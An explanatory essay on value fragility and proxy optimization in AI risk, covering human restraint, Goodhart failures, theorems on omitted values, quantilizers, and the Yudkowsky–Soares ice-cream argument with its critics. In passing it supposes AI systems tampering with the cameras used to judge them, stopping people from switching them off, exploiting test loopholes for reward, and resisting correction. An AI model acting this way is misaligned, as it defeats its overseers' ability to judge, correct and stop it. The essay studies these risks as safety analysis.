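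Lack of money explains less of this restraint than one might think. If poverty were the main restraint, richer people would go further. *Transitions in Illicit Drug Use Status Over 3 Years* cites an analysis in which the odds of moving from cannabis or cocaine use to dependence fell as income and education rose. Richer people may have other advantages, but lotteries separate wealth from those. A 2020 study of Swedish lottery players by Robert Östling, David Cesarini and Erik Lindqvist found no clear effect of large prizes on smoking or drinking years later. Most people in Sweden could already afford to smoke and drink too much.

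### The minority who go to extremes

Looking only at averages misses the people for whom these limits fail, such as the severely obese, the heaviest overusers of social media and drinkers who become dependent on alcohol. Is the average person or these extreme cases the relevant evidence?

The average person is the better guide to whether proxy values and the intelligence to pursue them are enough to produce extremes, because a typical person has both and doesn't go far. The heaviest users matter more for judging how much damage such values can do in a population, since a few percent of users consume a large share of most addictive products and suffer most of the harm.

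The share of people who go to an extreme also depends on the stimulus and the alternatives, so they aren't a fixed set of unusual people. In Vietnam, about a fifth of an ordinary army was addicted to opiates, and within a year nearly all of them were no longer addicted. Among soldiers who had used pure heroin five times or more, most became addicted. Individuals do differ in how vulnerable they are. Soldiers who had used opiates before the war, often as codeine cough syrup, were the most likely to become addicted, and a minority of rats preferred cocaine under the same laboratory conditions as the rest.

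Even long-term addicts respond to their circumstances, so their desire for the drug is very strong but not unlimited. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* followed a group of Australians with heroin dependence. At the start, 98.7% had used heroin in the past month, and 18 to 20 years later 24.4% had. Almost all of the fall came in the first eleven years. The later figure presumably excludes people who had died, so it makes the outcome look better than it was. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* describes a treatment that gave cocaine addicts modest payments for staying off the drug and taught them about its consequences. It kept them abstinent for longer than a 12-step programme did.

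Dutch trials prescribed heroin to people whom earlier treatments had failed, which removed the price, the illegality and the uncertain purity. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* reports that after a year, about 50% of those who received inhalable heroin with methadone had improved, against 27% on methadone alone. For injectable heroin it was 56% against 31%. When the supply stopped, 82% of those who had improved got worse quickly. A steady legal supply made this group's lives more orderly, so a good part of the damage had come from the struggle to get the drug. But their desire for it did not fade during the year they received it. The clinics controlled the supply, so the trials don't show what the patients would have done with an unlimited amount at home.

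### Wants and means

Some restraint clearly comes from what people want rather than from a lack of means. Some soldiers turned down heroin that was cheap, pure and in front of them, and some people would refuse Nozick's machine for the sake of a husband or a son. The response to caffeine, or to current in the two-lever experiment, also peaks because of what the agent wants, since it likes larger amounts less. This kind of restraint should survive better technology, unless the technology bypasses it, as an electrode in the hypothalamus bypasses satiation.

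Other restraint comes from limited means. People stop searching because searching is tiring, avoid drugs that are hard to buy, and go without pleasures that nobody has yet invented. Satisficing in Simon's original sense is restraint of this kind, although it looks like contentment. The house seller's acceptance price rose from $15,000 to $19,000 as soon as waiting cost little, even though what the seller valued had not changed.

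Fear of harm, which explains much of the restraint in the evidence on drugs, is harder to classify because it depends on both a want and a fact about the drug. People want to stay alive, healthy and respected, and they endorse that want on reflection. It discourages them from using cocaine because cocaine damages the heart. A harmless drug with the same effect would remove the restraint without changing the want, and the rise in acceptance from 29% to 53% when a pill replaced the machine suggests that many people would take such a drug. They might still keep their jobs and families, which a harmless drug would not threaten. It is unclear whether they would keep them if offered something as strong as hypothalamic stimulation, because that requires surgery to implant an electrode and almost nobody has faced the choice.

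## When a small error in values becomes a large loss

If better technology does weaken human restraint, how much that matters depends on how much harm pursuing slightly wrong values without restraint would do. The view that it would do great harm is called value fragility. A common definition in the AI debate, broader than the one about nearly worthless worlds, is that two slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions once something optimizes the world very hard for each. This covers any two sets of values, including those of two people. If it were true without exception, most people should worry about a neighbour's ideal future almost as much as about an AI system with slightly wrong values.

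A small error in values doesn't always become a large loss. If one person wants at least one paperclip to exist and another wants as many as possible, the second person's ideal world satisfies the first completely. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering might not mind a universe full of paperclips. So it is more useful to ask which small errors become large losses, and how much optimization pressure that takes.

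### Errors that stay small everywhere

Some small errors are provably harmless. Let *U*(*s*) be the true value of a state of the world *s*, let *V*(*s*) be its value according to the proxy, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε in any state. An agent picks *a*, the state with the highest *V*. Let *b* be the state with the highest *U*. Then:

- *U*(*a*) ≥ *V*(*a*) − ε, because the two values differ by at most ε in state *a*.
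- *V*(*a*) ≥ *V*(*b*), because *a* has the highest proxy value.
- *V*(*b*) ≥ *U*(*b*) − ε, because the two values differ by at most ε in state *b*.

Together, these give *U*(*a*) ≥ *U*(*b*) − 2ε. On a scale from 0 to 100 with ε = 3, the agent loses at most 6 points. It loses all 6 if, for instance, a state worth 90 and one worth 84 both look like 87 and it takes the worse one. The bound holds even if the agent compares every possible state.

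Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues informally for a similar conclusion in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace points out that people's values would probably differ somewhat even after long reflection, so human values cover a range and not a single point. If an AI system's values fell within that range, a future under its control should be no worse in expectation than one under the control of other humans. Incentives can also keep agents with a wider range of values in line, since even cruel people mostly behave when it is in their interest. Grace thinks this wider range is probably smaller for more capable agents. So an argument that nobody can align an AI system perfectly also has to say how close to perfect the alignment needs to be.

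Some replies to Grace accept the bound but deny that it covers the errors people fear, which are tiny in ordinary states and huge in a few rare ones. Suppose people judge an AI system by what they see through cameras. Training on their approval might give the system values that match theirs whenever the cameras work, but that rank a state where it has tampered with the cameras above all others. The error is small on average because tampering is rare in ordinary situations. The bound holds only if the error is small in every state, including states nobody has thought to check.

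### One bad option in ten thousand

Rare errors can matter a lot in a simple search. Suppose an agent looks at *n* random options and takes the one that looks best. Ordinary options have values spread uniformly from 0 to 100, and the agent judges them perfectly. But one option in 10,000 is a trap that looks better than any ordinary option and is worth nothing. The search includes at least one trap with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. If it includes none, the agent's choice is worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average.

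| Options searched | Chance that the search includes a trap | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 90.8 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 98.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 90.4 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 36.8 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 0.7 |

Searching more helps up to about 100 options. Beyond that, the agent gains very little by finding a 99.9 instead of a 99, and the growing risk of a trap outweighs that gain.

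A shopper who compares ten snacks is in the top row, where traps hardly matter. Moskowitz's 61 Dr Pepper formulas would have included a trap about 0.6% of the time. A firm that tests 50,000 recipes for the one shoppers find most appealing is in the bottom row, and will almost certainly sell a trap. Comparing only a few products doesn't protect shoppers if firms have already searched, because the products on the shelf are no longer a random sample. If ten firms each test 1,000 recipes and sell the most appealing one, a shopper who compares the ten products has in effect searched 10,000 recipes, and buys a trap 63% of the time.

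Testing is also a poor way to find such errors. The proxy in this example is wrong by 0.01 points on average, and a tester who checked 1,000 random options would miss the problem about 90% of the time. Good results on typical cases are therefore weak evidence about what a much wider search would find. Whether an AI system would search that widely is a separate dispute.

The example is pessimistic in two ways. Its traps are worthless, whereas the extra eating in Hall's trial was a moderate loss. The agent also chooses only once, but a shopper who feels ill after a snack can buy a different one next week. Learning from bad results removes much of the danger when people can see that a result is bad and can undo it, but it doesn't help in the camera case, where the result looks good.

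### Wrong weights and missing components

An agent can also be wrong about how much each good thing matters. Suppose someone divides a budget of 10 between two goods, *x* and *y*, and the true value of a split is 0.5 ln *x* + 0.5 ln *y*. The logarithm makes each extra unit of a good worth less than the one before, and it makes having none of either good infinitely bad. An agent with the wrong weights spends the budget in proportion to them:

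| Weights on *x* and *y* | Split chosen | Loss of true value | Evenly split budget that would be worth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 6 and 4 | 0.02 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 and 1 | 0.51 | 6.0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 9.9 and 0.1 | 1.61 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 0 | 10 and 0 | Unbounded | 0 |

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 cost as much as losing 2% of the budget. Leaving out *y* costs everything.

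The loss in the second row is small because states with almost no *y* score terribly on the proxy as well. A proxy can be very wrong about bad states without causing a large loss, provided that they still rank low. The ε bound doesn't explain the small loss, because the gap between the proxy and the true value grows without limit as *y* approaches zero, and so no finite ε covers every state.

Yudkowsky and Grace focus on different rows of the table. In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, using examples in which an agent lacks a single component of human values. An agent with every human value except boredom, for instance, might fill the future with one excellent moment that repeats forever. That example belongs in the bottom row. Grace replies that this shows only that "value is not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", which implies little about smaller errors.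 She expects training on a lot of data to produce errors more like those in the second row, and says she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. Valuing satisfaction a little more than joy, for example, doesn't sound catastrophic.

Grace compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators almost never leave out the nose because they learn from many faces. A child drawing from memory might forget it, and Grace thinks a person trying to write down human values from memory could leave out boredom in a similar way.

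Critics of the comparison point out that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent with goals looks for whatever scores highest. Searching for the image that a face-recognition model rates as most face-like usually produces something that doesn't look like a face. In the search example, a generator picks one option at random and meets a trap once in 10,000 tries. Defenders reply that an AI system could choose plans that resemble good ones instead of maximizing a learned score. This seems right for tasks that people already do well. It is harder to see how it would work for something nobody has achieved, because there are no good examples to resemble.

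In an intermediate kind of error, an agent cares about all the right things in nearly the right proportions but never becomes satiated with any of them. Suppose it maximizes 0.51*x* + 0.49*y*. A unit spent on *x* always counts for slightly more than a unit spent on *y*, however much *x* the agent already has, so it spends its whole budget on *x* and the loss is again unbounded. People are protected from this error because their desire for each good weakens as they get more of it.

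The loss from leaving out a component of value depends on whether other components can make up for it. If the true value were 0.5√*x* + 0.5√*y*, an agent that put all its resources into *x* would still get 71% of the best possible value. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires some components to be irreplaceable. Consciousness is plausibly one, since a world of beautiful things with nobody there to experience them may well be worth nothing. It is less clear that boredom is irreplaceable.

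### How measures fail under pressure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, two researchers who study this problem, sorted the failures that people group under Goodhart's law into four kinds in 2018. Supernormal stimuli offer an example of most of them:

- **Regressional:** the option with the highest score usually owes part of it to luck. The formula that wins a tasting of 61 will probably do a little worse next time.
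- **Extremal:** the measure tracks the target in the ordinary range and stops tracking it outside that range. Sweetness was a decent guide to nutrition in wild fruit and is a bad one in candy.
- **Causal:** the measure and the target go together without the measure causing the target, so raising the measure does nothing for the target. Fruit that is sweet also contains vitamins, but stirring sugar into a drink doesn't add any.
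- **Adversarial:** somebody else takes advantage of the measure. Cuckoos do this to their hosts, and firms do it to their customers.

Regressional failure is usually mild, but its severity depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any high score then comes from true value. The top scorer has an average true value of about 1.8 among 100 options, 2.7 among 10,000 and 3.4 among a million, so searching more options keeps helping.

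If the errors have heavy tails, huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For example, if the chance of an error larger than *z* is 1/*z*, the largest error among a million options is typically around a million, while the true values differ by only a few points. The true values then have almost no influence on which option scores highest, so the winner is about as good as an option chosen at random. This wastes the search, but it is a disaster only if the largest errors fall on bad options, as they do in the example with traps.

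In 2024, Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved a version of this result for language models trained on a learned reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. If the errors in the reward are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty keeps raising true value, but if they are heavy-tailed, a model can earn unlimited reward with no more true value than the original. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed.

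### What the theorems assume

Other theorems start from omitted values, as Yudkowsky did. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources and several attributes that people value. An AI system optimizes a proxy that covers only some of these attributes. They prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could lower it, spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and score higher.

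"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a platform that values ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diverse content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and quality. Suppose, as an invented starting point, that revenue and quality are at 1 each and the other two are at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14, when revenue and quality are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The proxy rises the whole way, from 2 to about 14. User benefit in the Kleinberg model can rise and fall in the same way.

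Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition, which they call compactness, under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually causes an arbitrarily large loss, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, compactness means that, for any chosen level of value, pushing the world far enough in any direction either requires more resources than are available or brings value below that level.

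In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. In his example, true value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, neither can go below zero, and the possible states are those where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Optimizing the proxy always ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. If both start at 3, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, because *y* has less room to fall. Compactness is too weak because it holds in both cases, so an agent can't use it to tell whether optimizing the proxy will leave things worse than they were. It is too strong because it rules out any scale of value on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies fail on such scales too.

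Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, under which fully optimizing a proxy makes things worse than doing nothing. It holds if some attribute that the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. In Neth's example, it holds when both goods start at 3 but not when they start at 2. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible states keep some omitted attribute above its minimum. It guarantees that full optimization misses the best outcome (about 6.64 in the example), but not that the result is worse than the present.

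Actual Balance is plausible for the real world if the proxy omits something like friendship or clean air. But it describes only where optimization ends, not how quickly true value falls or whether it rises first. Neth suggests optimizing a proxy until things start to get worse and then stopping, which works only if somebody notices in time and can stop the process.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether a test of closeness could screen out bad proxies. They imagine that developers deploy an AI system if its values pass the test, after which it optimizes the world with ever greater power. They call a proxy catastrophic if this drives the expected true value down to the lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and whatever method of optimization the system uses. They analyse three tests:

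1. **Few disagreements.** The world has finitely many states, and the proxy may differ from the true value in a limited share of them. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass as soon as the test allows a single disagreement. If they consider *k* states perfect, it has to get all of those wrong plus at least one more, so it can pass only when the test allows *k* + 1 (as long as people's values distinguish at least three levels).
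2. **Few large disagreements.** The states form a continuum, and the test limits how often the two values differ by more than a set tolerance. A catastrophic proxy can always pass, however strict the limits are. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a thin spike to the true value at the worst possible state.
3. **The same attributes.** The proxy rises with every attribute that people care about but may trade them off differently. Some proxy of this kind can push the world towards any state on the frontier, where raising one attribute requires lowering another. So the worst that can happen is the worst state on the frontier.

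A railway junction with two switches has four possible settings, one of which sends both trains onto the turn and makes them crash. If a proxy agrees with people about the other three settings but rates the crash as best, it makes only one error in four on a test that counts disagreements. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so a proxy could pass a test that allowed one error in a million and still rate a crash as best.

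The test on attributes uses the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that always increase with each attribute are still highest when the number of meals is as large as possible and satisfaction is zero. The proxy 0.51*x* + 0.49*y* has this kind of error.

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their thin spike as not particularly natural. To estimate the chances, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. Assuming that training favours simple values isn't enough, because which values count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. The results show that a system can be unsafe even if its values passed a test on nearly all states, but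 they give little reason to expect a catastrophic proxy in any particular system.

### Stopping short of the maximum

All of these results describe agents that maximize their proxy. An agent could avoid the worst outcomes by stopping earlier, and the simplest way to do this is satisficing, which here means accepting the first option that meets a fixed score. Suppose an agent in the search example draws options one at a time and takes the first that looks worth at least 90. It ends up with a trap about 0.1% of the time. With a threshold of 99.9, this rises to about 9%, so raising the threshold has much the same effect as searching more widely.

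A threshold alone doesn't make an agent moderate, because a trap passes every threshold and the agent may pick any option that passes. Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer because waiting is costly, but an agent that can search easily has no such reason to stop at the first one and might choose an extreme option as readily as a mild one. An agent that maximizes its probability of reaching the threshold may even prefer the extreme option. If its goal is only to make a million paperclips, it could keep recounting them, or stop people from switching it off before it finishes.

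Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter rule while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) includes her abstract, which describes a system that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a baseline, such as the actions a human trader might ordinarily take. It ranks these actions by the proxy and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how likely each action is under the baseline.

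This limits the damage from errors in the proxy, including errors that nobody has thought of. An action in the top fraction becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the baseline, and every other action becomes impossible. So for any kind of cost that is never negative, the expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the baseline's. In the search example, the baseline hits a trap once in 10,000 tries:

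| Fraction chosen from (*q*) | Chance of a trap | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the baseline) | 0.01% | 50.0 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 94.9 |
| 1% | 1% | 98.5 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 90.0 |

The quantilizer gets most of the benefit of a wide search at a small risk if its designers choose *q* well, but to do that they need some idea of how common and how harmful the traps are, which they lack. With a baseline of ordinary human actions, the system is also unlikely to do anything very new. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers but don't test them in their model. The bound on risk applies to each choice separately, so the total risk grows with use. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% that makes 1,000 independent choices will choose about ten traps on average, compared with 0.1 for random choices from the baseline. That is within the bound, but it is far too many if a single trap does irreversible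 damage.

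## The argument that greater capability removes human limits

The theorems about proxies describe agents that maximize, and most people don't. Some writers on AI risk answer that people stop short of extremes largely because they lack the means to go further, and that a more capable agent with equally imperfect values would not stop. Yudkowsky has argued along these lines since 2007, including in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares.

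### How far firms can push people

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, begins with people who died after playing online games for days without rest. He thought competition would push firms to keep making their games more engaging even after players started losing their jobs, although players need money to pay their subscriptions. In his hypothetical example, a game that is 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. He also thought candy bars already showed that firms keep making products more tempting after the products start to harm the buyer.

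Yudkowsky also doubted that willpower would hold. People can refuse temptations, but they evolved that ability to deal with ancestral ones, and using it takes effort. He described willpower as a supply of mental energy that runs out with use, then a popular theory in psychology. The theory has done badly since, and when Martin Hagger and colleagues tested it in 23 laboratories in 2016, they found almost no effect. The broader claim that resisting takes effort has better support, since participants in the Allcott experiment gave up money to keep their time limits.

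In 2007, Yudkowsky noted that playing video games until death was still the exception and warned that the problem could get a lot worse. A 2021 review by Matthew Stevens and colleagues estimated that about 2 to 3% of people worldwide had a gaming disorder. Without a comparable figure for 2007, we can't tell how much worse the problem has become, but the great majority of people have not gone to an extreme.

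### The argument in six steps

The 2007 essay is mostly about outside optimizers, which exploit people who can't fully resist. In the book, the agent itself gains the technology. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one when they could invent fast food. Pieced together from the essay, the book and Soares's summary, the full argument goes roughly like this:

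1. A process that shapes an agent by its results gives it proxy values, not a desire for whatever the process selects for.
2. Many different proxy values would have produced the same results. Someone who knows the process therefore can't tell what the agent would like best among options it has never met.
3. As the agent or its civilization becomes more capable, it gains options that its original environment lacked.
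4. The agent takes the options that score highest on its proxy values. Lack of means had held it back, so greater capability takes it further, and to odder places.
5. Those options are very bad by the standard of the original function, or of whoever shaped the agent.
6. Training an AI system is enough like evolution for all of this to apply to it.

If these steps hold, an AI system's helpful behaviour today is weak evidence about what it would do with much more power.

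*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, states the fourth step most clearly. The pessimist holds that as an optimizer gets stronger, anything it doesn't explicitly value drops out of the result. His example is parental love, which once led people quite reliably to spread their genes. Parents now have many ways to help a child that do nothing for their genes. He thinks people would abandon DNA altogether if they could move their minds onto computers, since hardly anyone cares about the molecule itself.

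The human case strongly supports the first and third steps. People want sex and children but not copies of their genes, and contraception let them separate the two. Critics of the argument rarely dispute this and concentrate on the other four steps.

### What an alien would have predicted

In the book's example, aliens who study human evolution work out that people will crave energy-rich food and salt. They might predict that people with advanced technology will want raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes on top. People actually mass-produce ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even someone who knew in detail how an AI system was trained would not know what it would do if it could control the future.

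Yudkowsky used to make a different point with ice cream, which was that no ancestral food combined so much sugar, salt and fat. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a commenter objected that this is false, because honey and animal fat both existed and anyone could have poured one over the other:

| Food | Sugar | Fat | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ice cream | 20% | 10% | 0.08% |
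| Half honey, half animal fat | 41% | 50% | 0.075% |
| 30% honey, 70% animal fat | 25% | 70% | 0.11% |

These figures treat animal fat as pure fat. Our ancestors could also have added salt from salt deposits or seawater. The same arithmetic undermines the candy bar example in the 2007 essay. A typical chocolate bar is about half sugar and a quarter fat. A mixture of two parts honey to one part fat is about 55% sugar and 33% fat, so with a pinch of salt it would contain more sugar, fat and salt than the bar.

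Yudkowsky replied, "Point conceded," but thought the analogy survived in another form. People ended up preferring a food that did not exist in the ancestral environment, that lacks the micronutrients that used to come with energy-rich food, and that depends on properties, such as being cold, that match nothing obvious about that environment. He offered men scrolling through pornographic images as a cleaner example of the old kind. The commenter who raised the objection apparently supplied the honey and fat that later appeared in the book, and Yudkowsky may have added the detail that the fat came from a bear.

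This concession changed the example from evidence that agents push their proxy values to extremes into evidence that it is hard to predict which option an agent will prefer. The commenter cited an experiment in which the best-liked ice cream had about 15% sugar and 15% fat, far below the concentrations that honey and fat can reach. As with Moskowitz's sweetened solutions, liking peaks well inside the available range, so ice cream is a rather poor example of people going to an extreme.

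One commenter on the exchange suggested why cold matters. Melted ice cream and warm cola taste far too sweet. People may have evolved to reject food beyond a certain sweetness, and chilling would let them get past that limit while their bodies still respond to the sugar. This is speculation, but it describes how a new technology could remove a limit without anyone intending it.

### Six people and a jar of bear fat

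The book's argument relies on readers finding the bear fat unappetizing. In *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025), the blogger Signore Galilei reports trying it. Galilei bought a jar from a Vermont company, choosing rendered rather than raw fat because raw fat can carry parasites, and served it with honey, flaky salt, bread and crackers to other participants in a writing residency. About ten people came, and six filled in a survey that asked them to rate the snack and ice cream out of 10.

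Three of the six preferred the ice cream (10 to 9, 9 to 7 and 9 to 7), two preferred the bear fat (10 to 7 and 8 to 6), and one gave both a 10. Both foods averaged 8.5. The blogger's own score for the bear fat was 6 or 7.

Signore Galilei lists several reasons not to generalize from this. Only people who wanted to try bear fat came, and only some of them stayed to answer. The snack was a novelty with expensive toppings, and tasters compared it with ice cream they remembered, which may have been ordinary. Yudkowsky suspected that some of his readers were keen to prove him wrong, and asked why nobody sells the snack if it is so good.

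Limited supply is a good explanation for why bear fat isn't popular, since people can't farm bears like cattle. But lard, tallow and honey are all easy to get, and honey with lard isn't a popular supermarket food either. Another commenter thought the reason was digestion. A meal of pure fat makes most people feel sick, whereas cream is an emulsion (tiny drops of fat in water) that people can eat by the bowl. If that is right, aliens who knew about human stomachs and farm animals as well as taste buds might have predicted something much closer to ice cream.

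How unpredictable the preference is therefore depends on what the aliens know and how hard they try. Ice cream is also much easier to explain after the fact than to predict. The human case moderately supports the second step. An observer who knows what shaped the agent can predict a lot about the kinds of things it will enjoy, but much less about which of them it will choose to produce.

### Enjoying a food and choosing it

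The tasters' ratings also show only that people like the predicted food when somebody gives it to them, which doesn't answer the question the argument raises. Signore Galilei makes a related point about AI, that it matters little whether we can name one possible world a powerful system would approve of, because we need to know which world it would bring about.

Suppose people preferred bear fat and ate ice cream only because bears are hard to farm. Greater capability would then let them switch to bear fat, just as the aliens predicted. That would be a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument needs human choices to become harder to predict as people gain power. But a commenter who noticed this also argued that bear fat is surely not the best possible food. People who could engineer any food and alter their own taste buds would probably choose something far stranger than bear fat or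 ice cream. They might even give up food and simulate the experience of eating.

This is a fair reply to the tasting, but it is a prediction about an untested situation. It also has to account for people who would refuse. Many people today avoid processed food because they dislike the idea of it, and many refuse Nozick's machine even in studies designed to reduce status quo bias. Defenders answer that engineers could satisfy these people too, for instance by breeding animals for extraordinary flavour in carefully designed surroundings. But someone who, on reflection, wants natural food would probably notice this and object.

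### Did anything go wrong in training?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that ice cream is not a failure of training. A person eats ice cream, gets a reward, and becomes more likely to eat it again, which is how reinforcement works. In machine learning, misgeneralization means that a system wrongly applies what it learned in training to new inputs. But a modern person never trained on the savanna. Evolution built the reward circuits, and each person then learns from the rewards in their own life. On Pope's account, a modern person is therefore a new copy of the system, training in new surroundings.

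Pope concludes that developers should not reward a system for bad actions if they want to avoid an equivalent of the human taste for ice cream. They choose both the training data and the rewards, while evolution couldn't choose what people would encounter or correct their rewards afterwards. Pope doesn't claim that this is easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape nobody knows. He also notes that most AI disaster scenarios involve a system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, whereas a person who likes ice cream behaves the same way throughout.

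His critics say that he is describing the wrong relationship. The example concerns the gap between what evolution selected for and what people pursue, and a person who follows their rewards perfectly can still fail to do what evolution selected for. One critic compares evolution to a language model's training, and a human lifetime to the model reading a prompt. The same critic notes that Pope's complaints about evolution also apply to language models. Training makes an enormous number of tiny adjustments, and companies train models to predict text because it is easy to do at scale, although they want useful answers.

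Pope seems right about the mechanism, and on his reading the danger lies in rewards that respond to things their designers never thought of. A system that finds a loophole in a test during training, and is rewarded for using it, is in much the same position as the first person to taste ice cream. This gives developers a reason to worry about reward hacking, but much less reason to expect a system with frozen weights (one that no longer learns) to develop a new taste after release. Such a system could, however, already have dispositions that no test has revealed.

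The human evidence can't establish that training resembles evolution. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that evolution selected only for how many gene copies survived, while developers can supply billions of examples of the outputs they want, which should constrain the result far more. The pessimist answers that the examples teach a system to seem good to its trainers, and that our ancestors would also have seemed to be pursuing fitness.

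Animal breeding is a closer parallel than natural selection, because breeders have a goal in mind. In the dialogue's examples, people have bred loyal dogs, but selecting the hens that laid the most eggs within a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist blames careless breeding, because a breeder who thought about the selection pressure could have foreseen the bullying.

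### Odd tastes and lasting drives

Some people accept that human tastes drifted but deny that they drifted far. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that ice cream would seem slightly abnormal to someone who knew people had evolved to like berries, but that people devoting their lives to eating as much sugar as they could without dying would be truly alien. By analogy, AI systems might end up with weird preferences but not extremely bizarre ones.

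The diet trials fit this description, since people overate and then stopped. But the people who judge how bizarre human tastes are share those tastes. An observer who cared only about fitness would see that humans have the food and medicine to raise large families but increasingly have fewer than two children each, which might look stranger than a sugar binge. Human developers would judge an AI system from the outside, as that observer judges us, so the comparison should reassure them less than it reassures people who share the tastes being judged.

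An opponent of pausing AI development gives a stronger version of the objection. An anthropologist studying people 100,000 years ago would have noticed empathy, parental instinct and a desire for revenge, not an effort to have as many babies as possible. The anthropologist might have predicted that these traits would last because ingrained reward systems produce them, and that prediction would have come true. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* similarly thinks aliens could have foreseen that civilized people would care about sex, sugar and fun.

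The persistence of human drives is good evidence that new options alone don't replace an agent's values with unrecognizable ones. It is weaker evidence about outcomes, since parental love stayed the same while the number of children fell by more than half. People also had no way to rewrite their reward systems, so the drives lasted without anyone having to show restraint. Appetite drugs now let people weaken one drive somewhat, and an AI system that could edit its own code might be able to change far more.

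The fifth step is about how bad the results are, which depends on the standard used. The loss is already large in terms of fitness, but in terms of people's considered preferences it is moderate for most people and severe for a minority. Neither loss comes close to making the world nearly worthless.

These changes happened slowly, which suggests another objection. People domesticated cattle thousands of years before they mass-produced ice cream, so they had many chances to notice what they were starting to overeat. On this view, nobody needs to predict the final product from first principles, just as a driver in fog needs to see only far enough ahead to stop. Yudkowsky's defenders can accept the comparison and argue that AI developers are moving too fast to stop when they see a problem. The comparison also assumes that developers can still correct course, which may not be true if a capable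 system resists correction.

### Would other people be just as dangerous?

The argument so far treats human values as the standard, but people's values differ from one another. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the case for value fragility doesn't apply to those differences too, since it sets no minimum size for a difference to matter.

Carlsmith has friends who think that endless repetition of one perfect experience would be fine, and others who would accept life in Nozick's experience machine. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of futures that have lost nearly all their value. If these friends kept their views after long reflection, they would be almost as dangerous to Yudkowsky's ideal future as an AI system that wants only paperclips. Such people aren't very rare, judging by surveys about the experience machine.

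Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander. Two lines of the San Francisco area's rail network share track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so passengers on that stretch can take either train. Further on, one line goes to Richmond and the other to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, two moral theories can agree that stealing from the poor is wrong but disagree completely about the ideal universe. A classical utilitarian might fill it with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might prefer it empty.

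The usual account of how AI values go wrong also fits people well. Soares expects early AI minds to be messy collections of drives that resolve their conflicts in unpredictable ways, but people also have conflicting drives. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its values. His argument applies equally to a human who reflects for a million years.

Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that each person should trust only themselves with great power. It might even imply that nobody could trust their own future self, because reading a book or falling in love could change a person's values slightly. Carlsmith stresses that Yudkowsky doesn't believe this. Carlsmith himself thinks that a great many people, if they controlled the future, would make it far better than one filled with paperclips.

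If that is right, something must keep ordinary human differences from becoming catastrophic. One possibility is that people share a biology and similar upbringings, which AI systems may lack. Another is that human wants tend to satiate, and Carlsmith asks whether developers could give AI systems values that satiate too. But selfish wants differ a great deal, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. So Carlsmith attributes much of the restraint to the balance of power. Because of courts, elections, and most people's inability to overpower the rest, people don't have to rely on their neighbours to use unlimited power well.

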